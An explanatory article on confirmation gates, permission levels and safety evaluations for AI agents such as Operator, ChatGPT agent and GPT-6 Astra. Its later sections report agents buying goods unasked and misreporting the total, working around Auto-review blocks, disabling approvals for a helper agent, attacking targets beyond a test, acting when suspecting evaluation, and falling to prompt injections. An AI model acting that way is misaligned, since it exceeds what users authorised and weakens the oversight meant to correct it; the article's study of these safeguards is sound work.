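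The two schemes rank the folder and the groceries in opposite orders. The tool rating puts the groceries higher because they cost money, while the folder costs nothing and the user can change the setting back. Under the taxonomy, the reviewer also considers other people's privacy and what remains after the user undoes the action. If the folder holds medical letters, most people would probably prefer an unwanted grocery order. A developer using OpenAI's factors could reach the same conclusion by counting copies of the files as part of what must be undone.

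The label removal gets similar grades, but for different reasons. The tool rating covers every use of the tool, so it is medium whether the assistant changes three emails or 3,000. The impact level applies to the particular action and could fall to minimum for three emails.

Neither scheme accounts for what the assistant might do with the results of a search. Under Meta's rule, an assistant that reads strangers' messages and the user's private mail already has two of the three properties. Each of the five write actions would add the third, so even saving a draft would require some form of supervision. Supervising drafts makes sense if an attacker could use one to get data out, but the rule doesn't help a developer decide which of the five actions needs the most care.

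### When the same email is trivial or ruinous

Emailing "Yes, I agree" is trivial in reply to a lunch invitation, but in reply to a lawyer's settlement offer it could mean the sender loses a house. A critic could therefore argue that grading actions in advance is pointless, because the stakes depend on facts that nobody knows until the assistant is about to act.

Some evidence supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators who classified an action the same way sometimes still disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant. They concluded that no single policy would suit every situation, and suggested letting users set their own. For example, one user might allow any change that doesn't affect other people, while another might want to approve anything that could alter how others see them.

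A developer can answer much of the objection by treating the grade as a default and raising it when the recipient, amount or volume is unusual. Ordinary software can check these facts just before the action, without understanding the user's life. A £40 grocery order might keep its usual grade while a £400 one gets a higher one. Sharing a folder with one colleague might need less care than opening it to anyone with the link. IMDA suggests that users could require approval for purchases above an amount they choose. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

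These checks have gaps too. An assistant with a £50 limit could place ten orders of £49, so the limit should also apply to the total over a day or a week. A list of trusted recipients can help with email, but the user has probably written to the lawyer before, so the lawyer would count as trusted. The reply goes to one known person and involves no payment, so checks on recipient, amount and volume would miss the danger in what it says.

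An assistant that reads the email and judges the stakes itself can get them wrong, because the same model may already have misread the settlement offer, or a hidden instruction may have caused it to rate the reply as harmless. A safer design would let the model raise the default grade but never lower it. The user could still lower it through a fixed rule, such as one that allows short replies to a partner without confirmation.

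The developer could also require approval for every email, which would cover the lawyer's but would also interrupt the user over lunch plans. OpenAI's white paper warns that people who must approve many decisions have less time to think about each one. Context-dependent grades avoid some of those requests, but for email the developer still has to choose between asking too often and relying on the model to recognise when a short reply matters.

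## Where Operator and ChatGPT stop to ask

OpenAI wanted Operator to ask before sending any email, however minor. Asking was one of four ways Operator could handle a request. It could also go ahead without asking, require the user to watch, or refuse.

### Operator's four treatments

Operator took steps such as searching for shoes or opening a shop's checkout page without asking. Its system card doesn't list the steps that need no approval, so this group includes any step the other three treatments don't cover.

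OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising actions that affect "the state of the world", such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Operator did the preparation and stopped at the last step. In one example, a user asks it to delete every email under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. Operator selects the emails and asks whether to proceed, so the user can check the selection before it deletes them.

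Operator used watch mode on websites where a mistake could do more damage. OpenAI's example is email services, where Operator might accidentally share sensitive information. When Operator paused, the user saw a warning and could keep the task paused or return to monitor it. Watch mode could check that the user was there, but not that they understood what was happening on the screen.

Operator refused some tasks, such as banking transactions, stock trades, and high-stakes decisions, even if the user would have approved every step. OpenAI called these "proactive refusals" and tied them to the product's early stage. It was worried about the harm a mistake would do to the user. These refusals differ from the refusal to order a regulated chemical, because most people who want to move money between their own accounts mean no harm.

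Operator was designed to refuse certain tasks, ask for confirmation before certain actions and use watch mode on certain websites, so more than one of these safeguards could apply at once. A user who asked it to answer an email in Gmail had to stay on the page and also approve the reply. Operator could pay a shop if the user confirmed the purchase, but it wasn't supposed to make a bank transfer even with confirmation.

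OpenAI added a monitor that could pause Operator anywhere if the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection. Confirmations also helped against these attacks. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Operator to check their email, and one message contains an instruction to take a survey. Operator reports the message and asks whether to open the link.

### Buying a pair of shoes

OpenAI's example of buying shoes can show all four treatments if we add a few complications. Suppose a user asks Operator for black running shoes in size 9 for under $90.

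1. Operator searches three shops and compares their prices. It doesn't ask, because nothing has changed yet.
2. It puts a pair in the basket and opens the checkout page. The basket has changed, but Operator hasn't finalised anything, so it would probably continue.
3. The shop asks for a password and a card number. Operator hands the browser to the user, who types them in.
4. The user remembers a discount code in their Gmail inbox and asks Operator to find it. Operator can look for the code only while the user watches.
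5. Operator enters the code and asks whether to place the order.
6. The bank declines the card because the account is nearly empty. The user asks Operator to transfer $100 from their savings, and Operator refuses.

The confirmation at step 5 is the user's best chance to notice that Operator has chosen size 8. It works only if the size is visible and the user looks for it. Entering the card number at step 3 isn't a substitute, because the user may be thinking about the card rather than the shoes.

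Watch mode protects the information on a site, even when the task is trivial. Finding the discount code may save only a few dollars, but it makes sense that it requires the closest supervision, because the inbox could also contain medical letters and password reset codes.

### What ChatGPT agent kept and changed

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before taking the same kind of action, one that changes the state of the world. It also began testing a separate class of "critical" actions, which included financial transactions, high-stakes communications and changes to permissions, such as those on cloud documents. Giving strangers access to a cloud folder of medical letters would therefore fall in the same class as making a payment.

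The class of critical actions shows which missed confirmations worried OpenAI most. But the system card doesn't describe a different approval request for these actions, so the user may have seen the same kind of question before buying socks as before sharing a folder.

Watch mode became stricter in one way, because it now stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account. In the shoe example, the user would have had to keep watching after the agent left Gmail and returned to the shop. This is sensible because the agent might still have private information from the inbox in its context and could type it into the shop's form. The rule covered only the visual browser, so it would not have applied if the agent had read the same inbox through a connector.

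OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods. The agent was meant to refuse high-stakes decisions about housing, jobs or credit if they relied on highly sensitive personal data. A user could still sign it in to a bank's website, where it could presumably look up a balance under supervision but was supposed to refuse transfers.

### What still holds in ChatGPT Work

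For browser tasks, OpenAI now points users to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which runs on a remote computer.

OpenAI has kept the confirmation step and now describes it more precisely. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask before an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Booking a table and making a payment both qualify. This covers irreversible actions and many consequential ones.

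One of the suggested tasks is to reconcile invoices and update the records in a user's accounting software, but the help page doesn't explain whether ChatGPT would ask before each change, once for the whole batch or not at all. OpenAI gives more specific triggers for asking in the browser built into the desktop app, including purchases, deletions and sharing personal information.

OpenAI still treats some critical actions separately. ChatGPT Work launched with the GPT-5.6 models, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for financial transactions and high-stakes communications, but no longer for changes to permissions.

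OpenAI seems to have removed watch mode. In June 2026, it still listed the mode among ChatGPT agent's safeguards, but the cloud browser's help page doesn't mention it. The cloud browser has nearly the opposite design, since a user can start a task, close the computer and leave ChatGPT working. ChatGPT pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Once the user has signed in, the session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

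The user now decides in advance which websites ChatGPT may visit. By default, it asks before using a new site. The user can also let it approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also notes that these settings control only access, and that consequential actions need separate confirmation. Approving a mail site takes much less work than watching every step there, but it gives the user no chance to stop ChatGPT while it copies the wrong paragraph into a form.

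It is harder to tell which refusals still hold. OpenAI warns on its help page that ChatGPT may restrict some actions in the cloud browser but doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether account transfers are still restricted. The ban on trading no longer covers all of ChatGPT, because some plugins now let users trade assets.

### Permission levels for connected apps

ChatGPT can also act through connected apps, which call another service's tools without a browser. OpenAI offers up to four permission levels for these apps, depending on the app and the account.

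| Permission level | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads without asking, but asks before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead with low-risk actions, and may ask about or refuse others |
| Allow all actions | Takes any supported action without further approval requests |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. ChatGPT may therefore have more freedom than "Allow read actions" would give it, even if the user has never opened the settings.

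People with eligible personal accounts can choose a default level for all their apps, and sometimes a different level for one app or connected account. Someone with two Gmail accounts might let ChatGPT make low-risk changes in their newsletter account but have it always ask in their work account.

In an organisation-managed workspace, OpenAI lets administrators choose the default level and set a different one for an app. For apps that support it, administrators can also allow only read actions or select which actions are available. If they select the actions themselves, they can decide whether actions added to the app later start switched on. For example, an administrator could allow new read actions automatically but keep new write actions off, even if the account's existing permission scope allowed them.

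OpenAI doesn't offer "Allow all actions" as a standard default for a whole workspace. The standard selector for a whole personal account doesn't include it either, though it may be available for an individual app or connection. OpenAI labels it Elevated Risk. *Elevated Risk labels* says that features with this label have risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most often prompt injection. OpenAI's usual warranties for generally available services don't cover these features.

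When ChatGPT needs approval, it may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse or choose "Allow once", which approves only that action. "Allow low-risk actions" approves that action and future low-risk actions through the same connected account. Some personal accounts also offer "Always allow", which lets supported actions run without further requests.

The card shows the user only the current action, but "Always allow" could also cover later ones. If ChatGPT asks to add "Dentist, 3pm" to a calendar, "Allow once" adds the appointment. "Always allow", if the card offers it, could also let ChatGPT cancel next week's meetings without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

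### What counts as low-risk

In its help pages on app permissions, OpenAI explains that an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending a message or invitation, making a purchase, changing sharing settings, and creating, editing or deleting a file or record. The pages don't define "low-risk" or list the actions that qualify.

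Read literally, this covers almost every write action, because changing anything in a connected app affects another service. If they all needed approval, "Allow low-risk actions" would differ little from "Allow read actions". So some write actions presumably count as low-risk in some circumstances, but the user can't tell which. For example, creating an empty document or renaming a file that ten colleagues are using might run without asking for approval.

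A reviewer cannot check a feature against a category that OpenAI hasn't defined. They would have to try each write action with harmless test data, record when ChatGPT asks, and repeat the test after updates. OpenAI may still have good reasons for keeping the category flexible. A fixed list could go out of date as apps add actions, and editing a shopping list is less risky than editing a contract.

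### How plugins handle money

Financial transactions have a stricter rule. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, certain plugins (packages that can include one or more connected apps) let users review and confirm transactions, including asset trades, inside ChatGPT. These actions are intended for adults with a ChatGPT account registered in the United States and an eligible account with the financial provider.

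The user has to confirm every trade separately in a process that the provider controls, even if they have installed the plugin or saved an app permission. The provider then carries out the trade. OpenAI advises users to check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the trade went through.

With a plugin, ChatGPT can help prepare a trade that Operator would have refused, but the provider's system requires the user's approval. This protects the user if ChatGPT fails to ask. It doesn't help if the user asks for 10 shares and then approves an order for 100, and the provider can't know what they asked ChatGPT for.

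### Training the model to ask, or making the software stop it

A developer can train the model to recognise when it should ask. The developer can also have ordinary software check each proposed action and block it until the user approves. Most of Operator's confirmations relied on training, while software enforces the provider's control over trades.

Training suits a browser because the model has to interpret pages its developers have never seen. Operator acted through clicks and keystrokes. A click 640 pixels across and 410 down could mean "next photo" or "place order", and a simple program couldn't distinguish them from the coordinates alone. The model can distinguish them from the screenshot, even if the order button has an unusual label such as "Complete my adventure".

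But OpenAI's own tests show that a trained model can fail to ask for confirmation. It might click a button without detecting that it places the order immediately, or a hidden instruction might cause it to act as if the user had already agreed. When OpenAI made Operator's model available to outside developers in March 2025, it asked testers to look for missed confirmations. It concluded that mistakes were still possible and that developers needed to oversee the model carefully.

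OpenAI has since made the trained gate easier to change by training GPT-5.6 to follow a confirmation policy in the system message, the instructions that the model receives before the user's request. If OpenAI finds that ChatGPT is cancelling subscriptions without asking, it can add cancellations to the policy without retraining the model. Outside developers can also set their own confirmation policies, though OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions still apply. The gate is still a trained one because it relies on the model to follow the policy.

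Enforced gates are easier to build for connected apps, where the software has access to the tool's name and inputs. If the rule is to ask before every call to `send_email`, the software can hold the email until the user clicks "Allow", regardless of the model's output. But a rule can miss actions it should cover. A tool called `create_event` might email an invitation to everyone on the guest list, and a rule that covers only `send_email` would never stop it. The same would happen if the software relied on a label that wrongly described the tool as read-only.

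Software can also limit an agent without asking about each action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, its coding agent, runs on a user's computer in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, Codex has no network access and can typically work only in the current project's folder. A separate approval policy determines when it must ask the user. If Codex fails to recognise that a command is dangerous, the sandbox can still stop it from deleting files in other folders, but may not protect the project.

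OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Auto-review, in which the company's most advanced models review important actions in connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. The reviewing model may catch a mistake that the acting model missed. But it has to judge what is important and what the user authorised, so it can fail where a fixed rule would not.

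### Chrome and Magentic-UI

Google combined these approaches when it designed an agent for its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Google's security team described a fixed check against a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. The agent must get the user's permission before it goes to one of these sites or signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager.

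For purchases, payments and messages, Google wrote only that the agent would try to pause for permission or ask the user to finish the step. This hedged wording fits the task, since software can check a web address against a list, but it is harder to write a rule that recognises the final payment button on every shop's website. Google therefore added a second model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model sees information about the action but not the page's raw content, which makes it harder for a hidden instruction on the page to mislead it.

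In Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, developers mark each action the agent can take as always, never or maybe needing approval. A language model decides which of the "maybe" actions need it. Users can change how often the system asks, and can give it a list of websites that it needs permission to go outside.

These three labels show a reviewer which decisions depend on a fixed rule and which depend on a model's judgment. But in a browser, the most important action is often a click, and a developer can't sensibly mark every click "always" or "never". Clicking to enlarge a photo of the shoes and clicking to buy them would both be "maybe", so the purchase would still depend on a model recognising the button.

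## Measuring whether the assistant asks when it should

Evaluators can measure how often a model recognises an action that needs approval, such as clicking the button that places an order, by giving it many tasks that include such an action and counting how often it asks first. OpenAI published the first figures of this kind, for Operator, in January 2025. The company has since withdrawn the product and replaced the test, but the figures are still the baseline for later results.

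### Operator's mistakes and missed requests

When OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
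- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

A confirmation gate would help with some of these more than others. A user who sees the wrong name on a draft email will probably stop it, but one who sees "Remind you on 14 May?" can catch a wrong date only by remembering which day the doctor said.

After training the model to ask, OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Its average confirmation recall was 92%. The company also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain the calculation. The two numbers are close, so OpenAI may have assumed that asking first always prevents harm from a mistake. That would be true only if users read the request and notice the problem.

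The average could also hide low recall in one category, since OpenAI didn't publish recall for each. If Operator had scored 95% in 19 categories and 35% in the last one, its average would still be 92%. A reviewer would worry much more if the weak category was deleting files than if it was accepting cookies.

Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks outright, such as bank transfers, and it refused 94% of them in a test with synthetic examples.

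### ChatGPT agent's scores

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it published results for the new agent and, on two of the tests, for both versions of Operator.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, all relevant actions | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Recall before changing permissions | Not given | Not given | 100.0% |
| Recall before high-stakes communications | Not given | Not given | 99.9% |
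| Recall before financial transactions | Not given | Not given | 100.0% |
| Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The overall recall scores are too close to show that any of the three models asked more reliably than the others. The highest and lowest differ by 1.3 percentage points. OpenAI didn't give the size of the later test, but on a test of 607 tasks that gap would be about eight tasks. The original Operator also scored slightly lower here than in its own system card, so OpenAI may have changed the test or the model in between.

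OpenAI warned that 91.0% underestimates how often ChatGPT agent asked when it should have. It found that a large fraction of the failures were "false negatives", which presumably means that the agent had behaved correctly and the test marked it wrong. If half the failures were false negatives, the true recall would be 95.5%. OpenAI didn't say how large the fraction was, or whether the scores for Operator had the same problem.

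The results are much better for critical actions, where a missed request matters most. If the overall test included these actions, nearly all the misses must have involved less serious ones. But the number of attempts matters for scores this high. An agent that asked in all of 100 attempts could still have a true miss rate of almost 4%, while 1,000 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%. A score of 99.9% needs at least 667 attempts if it is a simple proportion, although these could be repeated runs of far fewer scenarios. OpenAI didn't give the number of attempts for any of the three.

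It did give the numbers for two smaller tests. In one, the company's staff tried eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. In the other, the agent refused all ten requests to make high-stakes decisions using sensitive personal data. Eight passes out of eight is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true pass rate as low as 68%.

ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, up from 2% for the o3 version of Operator. Its recall on financial transactions suggests that it would usually still ask before completing a transfer. Asking would help a user who had typed the wrong amount, but not one whom a fraudster had persuaded to send the money, because that user would approve the transfer.

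### What the percentages imply over many tasks

Five serious errors in 100 prompts give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The *Wilson interval*, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% range of about 2% to 11%. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation is meant for a random sample of what users would ask, and OpenAI chose the prompts to resemble the tasks it expected.

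If the true rate were 5% and confirmations prevented 90% of errors, whether serious or trivial, the remaining rate would be 0.5%, or 5,000 serious errors per million tasks. Using the ends of the Wilson interval instead of 5% gives a range of about 2,000 to 11,000. The number would be lower if confirmations worked best on the most serious errors, and higher if users approved requests without reading them.

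The chance that an assistant skips an approval also grows with the number of approvals a task needs. If a user asks it to cancel ten meetings, it should ask before each one. At 92% recall, the chance that it asks all ten times is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so the chance that it cancels at least one meeting without asking is about 57%.

This calculation assumes that every gate has the same chance of a miss and that misses are independent. In practice, misses may cluster. For example, a model that wrongly concludes the user approved the whole list might cancel every meeting without asking. If all misses clustered like this, only about 8% of these tasks would have any. If misses are independent, raising recall from 95.5% to 99.9% would cut the chance of at least one miss in ten gates from about 37% to about 1%.

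Most failures to ask for confirmation do no harm, because the action is the one the user wanted. If 5% of tasks include a serious error and the model fails to ask at 8% of the points where it should, both should happen in 0.4% of tasks, or 4,000 per million. This estimate assumes that a model is no more likely to skip asking when it is making a mistake, but the same misunderstanding can cause both. A model that takes "Continue" to mean "show me the total" may place an unwanted order without asking, because it hasn't identified the action as a purchase.

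### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Operator's best-known failure combined the two in this way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates it to 7 February 2025, about two weeks after Operator launched. Geoffrey A. Fowler described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He signed in to grocery delivery services so it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved on to Instacart, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

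The eggs cost $13.19. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag, bringing the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

Operator treated a request to search as an order to buy and didn't ask before paying. A confirmation request would have let Fowler stop the purchase before he considered the price. He may have made the limits of the task less clear by letting Operator add eggs to a basket, but he never asked it to buy anything.

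OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun work on stricter requirements for transactions and better ways to detect ambiguous situations where the model should ask.

One purchase can't show how often this happened, but a product with 92% recall would be expected to sometimes act without asking. ChatGPT agent's score of 100.0% on financial transactions suggests that OpenAI made progress over the next five months, but it is less clear whether the new test would have caught this mistake. A test made up of requests such as "buy these shoes" measures whether the agent asks when the user has told it to buy something. Fowler asked for information, so a test would also need to include searches that could lead to purchases.

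### What the 2025 tests left out

OpenAI published no figure for how often Operator or ChatGPT agent asked when it didn't need to, and recall alone can't show this.

OpenAI did measure this kind of error for Operator's other safeguards. The prompt injection monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. In a standard test of harmless conversational requests, Operator unnecessarily refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have tested confirmations in a similar way by including harmless steps, such as opening a checkout page, and counting how often the agent interrupted the user.

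The 2025 results also don't show whether the agent still asked when someone tried to trick it. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions, and the final model was susceptible to 23% of them, down from 62% without safeguards. In a separate test, the monitor missed one of 77 attempts. OpenAI described confirmations as "speed bumps" for attackers who got past these defences.

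It is unknown how much the confirmation requests slowed an attacker down. Recall on ordinary tasks doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction would lead the agent to believe that the user had already agreed, so the test would have to count confirmation requests during attacks.

### What the confirmation policy changes

OpenAI introduced the confirmation policy in the system message in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI also wrote a new version of its confirmation test and ran older models on it for comparison. Scores from this version therefore can't be compared with the 91% and 92% from 2025.

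OpenAI also began tracking unnecessary confirmation requests before release. It took conversations representative of recent ChatGPT use, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This covers part of what the 2025 tests left out, but only in ordinary conversations, where the reasons for and against asking differ from those for an agent halfway through a hotel booking.

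In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a test that measures what happens after the agent acts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which powers dots, and three GPT-5.6 models on tasks in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions, and counted what it calls misaligned outcomes, such as payments the user hadn't authorised.

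| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
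| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI presumably calculated each rate using only the tasks where that outcome was possible.

The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by 57% and its unauthorised transactions by 81%. For Astra, the reductions were 12% and 37%. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, which suggests that most of the improvement between the two models came from training. The policy is still useful for Astra because it reduced unauthorised transactions, the mistakes that cost users money, from 6.8% to 4.3%.

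The policy did less to stop data leaks. Sol's rate fell by 38%, and Astra's rose slightly, probably by chance. One possible reason is that typing into a form looks less like a step needing approval than a payment does.

Astra's 4.3% comes from tasks that OpenAI made difficult, so it isn't the rate at which Astra makes unauthorised payments in everyday use. It also isn't comparable with ChatGPT agent's 100.0% recall on financial transactions, which measures whether the agent asked. An agent that asks to buy one software licence and then buys ten would pass that test but still make an unauthorised transaction. The newer test is closer to what matters to a reviewer, though OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks behind each percentage.

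OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, that on its internal benchmark for safe computer use, Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed the benchmark and used it to test Astra during training, so an independent test would be better evidence for the comparison with Anthropic's model.

### Deleting other people's work

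Coding agents can make a mistake similar to a wrong purchase. For example, a user might edit a file while an agent is working on it, then ask the agent to undo its changes. If the agent restores the copy from before it started, it follows the instruction but also deletes the user's edits.

OpenAI tests whether its models avoid accidents like this. GPT-5.4 Thinking performed about as well as the earlier coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at preserving users' changes, and much better than earlier models at undoing only its own work after a long session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 improved on both tests.

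GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in another respect. OpenAI had both models redo the last step of coding sessions from inside the company, with another model simulating the responses from outside systems. GPT-5.5 was more likely to act when the user was only asking a question, which is close to what Operator did with the eggs. It was also more likely to ignore limits on which code it could change. Nearly all of these cases were low-severity, and the rate of serious cases was 0.01% for both models.

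Anthropic's models have also improved on a test of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially less reckless and destructive than Opus 4.7 and refused fewer legitimate requests.

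The second finding about Opus 4.8 matters because an agent can avoid deleting anything by refusing to do much. A drop in both destructive actions and refusals suggests that the model got better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. These results don't show how often it avoided damage by asking the user, which a reviewer would need to know before relying on a confirmation gate.

### Staying within what the user authorised

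An agent can also exceed its instructions without destroying anything. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated responses from outside systems. It looked for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. A monitoring model flagged 34 cases for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

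In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to set up a helper agent that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the changes once they met certain conditions. Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions. Testing only whether Astra asks before its own actions would miss this, because the danger came from the helper, which no longer had to ask. A developer could prevent this by letting only a person change the approval setting.

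In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Another test begins just after Auto-review blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a very similar action, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the software itself, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but 19% is high for a model that is supposed to stop and ask.

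The UK AI Security Institute found a weakness that confirmation recall wouldn't show. It gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It often tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including cases in which its reasoning identified them as automated.

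A test that counts requests for confirmation would give Astra credit for asking even when nobody had answered. A confirmation gate works only if the agent waits for a real answer, so a test should include users who refuse, approve something different from what the agent proposed, or don't reply.

Clearer instructions helped. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

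### Agents that keep working

Dots can work for long periods and receive messages from strangers while their users are away, so OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and tested them under attack. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attempts to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. None succeeded. Another 2,638 attempts, in which the attacking model revised its email after each failure, also failed.

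These results partly fill the gap in the 2025 tests, since they measure whether an attacker can cause an action that the user didn't approve. They may also depend on which attacks were used. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra itself with 1,810 attacks, including some against coding tools. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

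Human testers found some weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and retested some of the scenarios, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask permission. It reported that the changes worked in those scenarios. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch, but OpenAI judged that exploiting them usually took both a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

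An approval can also go out of date while a dot is working. In 49 test tasks, OpenAI changed the situation partway through, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change in permission. In the other four, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was still allowed to do.

Dots had more trouble when one task followed another. OpenAI gave them a first task, several related ones and a final one, and often changed what they were allowed to do without telling them directly, so they had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and the confirmation policy. The monitor flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but the increase suggests that a reviewer should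 test an always-on agent over a long series of tasks, because single-task results could make it look safer than it is.

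## Asking the user, or making the action undoable

Confirmation recall measures whether the assistant asks, but a user who has already approved fifty similar requests that day may approve the next one carelessly. Developers can also make actions easier to reverse, so that a careless approval does less damage.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Claude classified the calls because privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data.

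Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is a share of calls rather than tasks, so at that rate a task of 300 calls would include two or three irreversible ones on average. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times before it does anything irreversible. An assistant that mostly sends email and buys groceries would probably have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

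Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

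Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the interruptions had many causes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more of their input.

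An interruption also has to come in time. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but someone who sees "Email sent" is too late to stop the email. The shift from approving actions to monitoring them therefore makes more sense for the 99.2% of calls that appeared reversible than for the rest.

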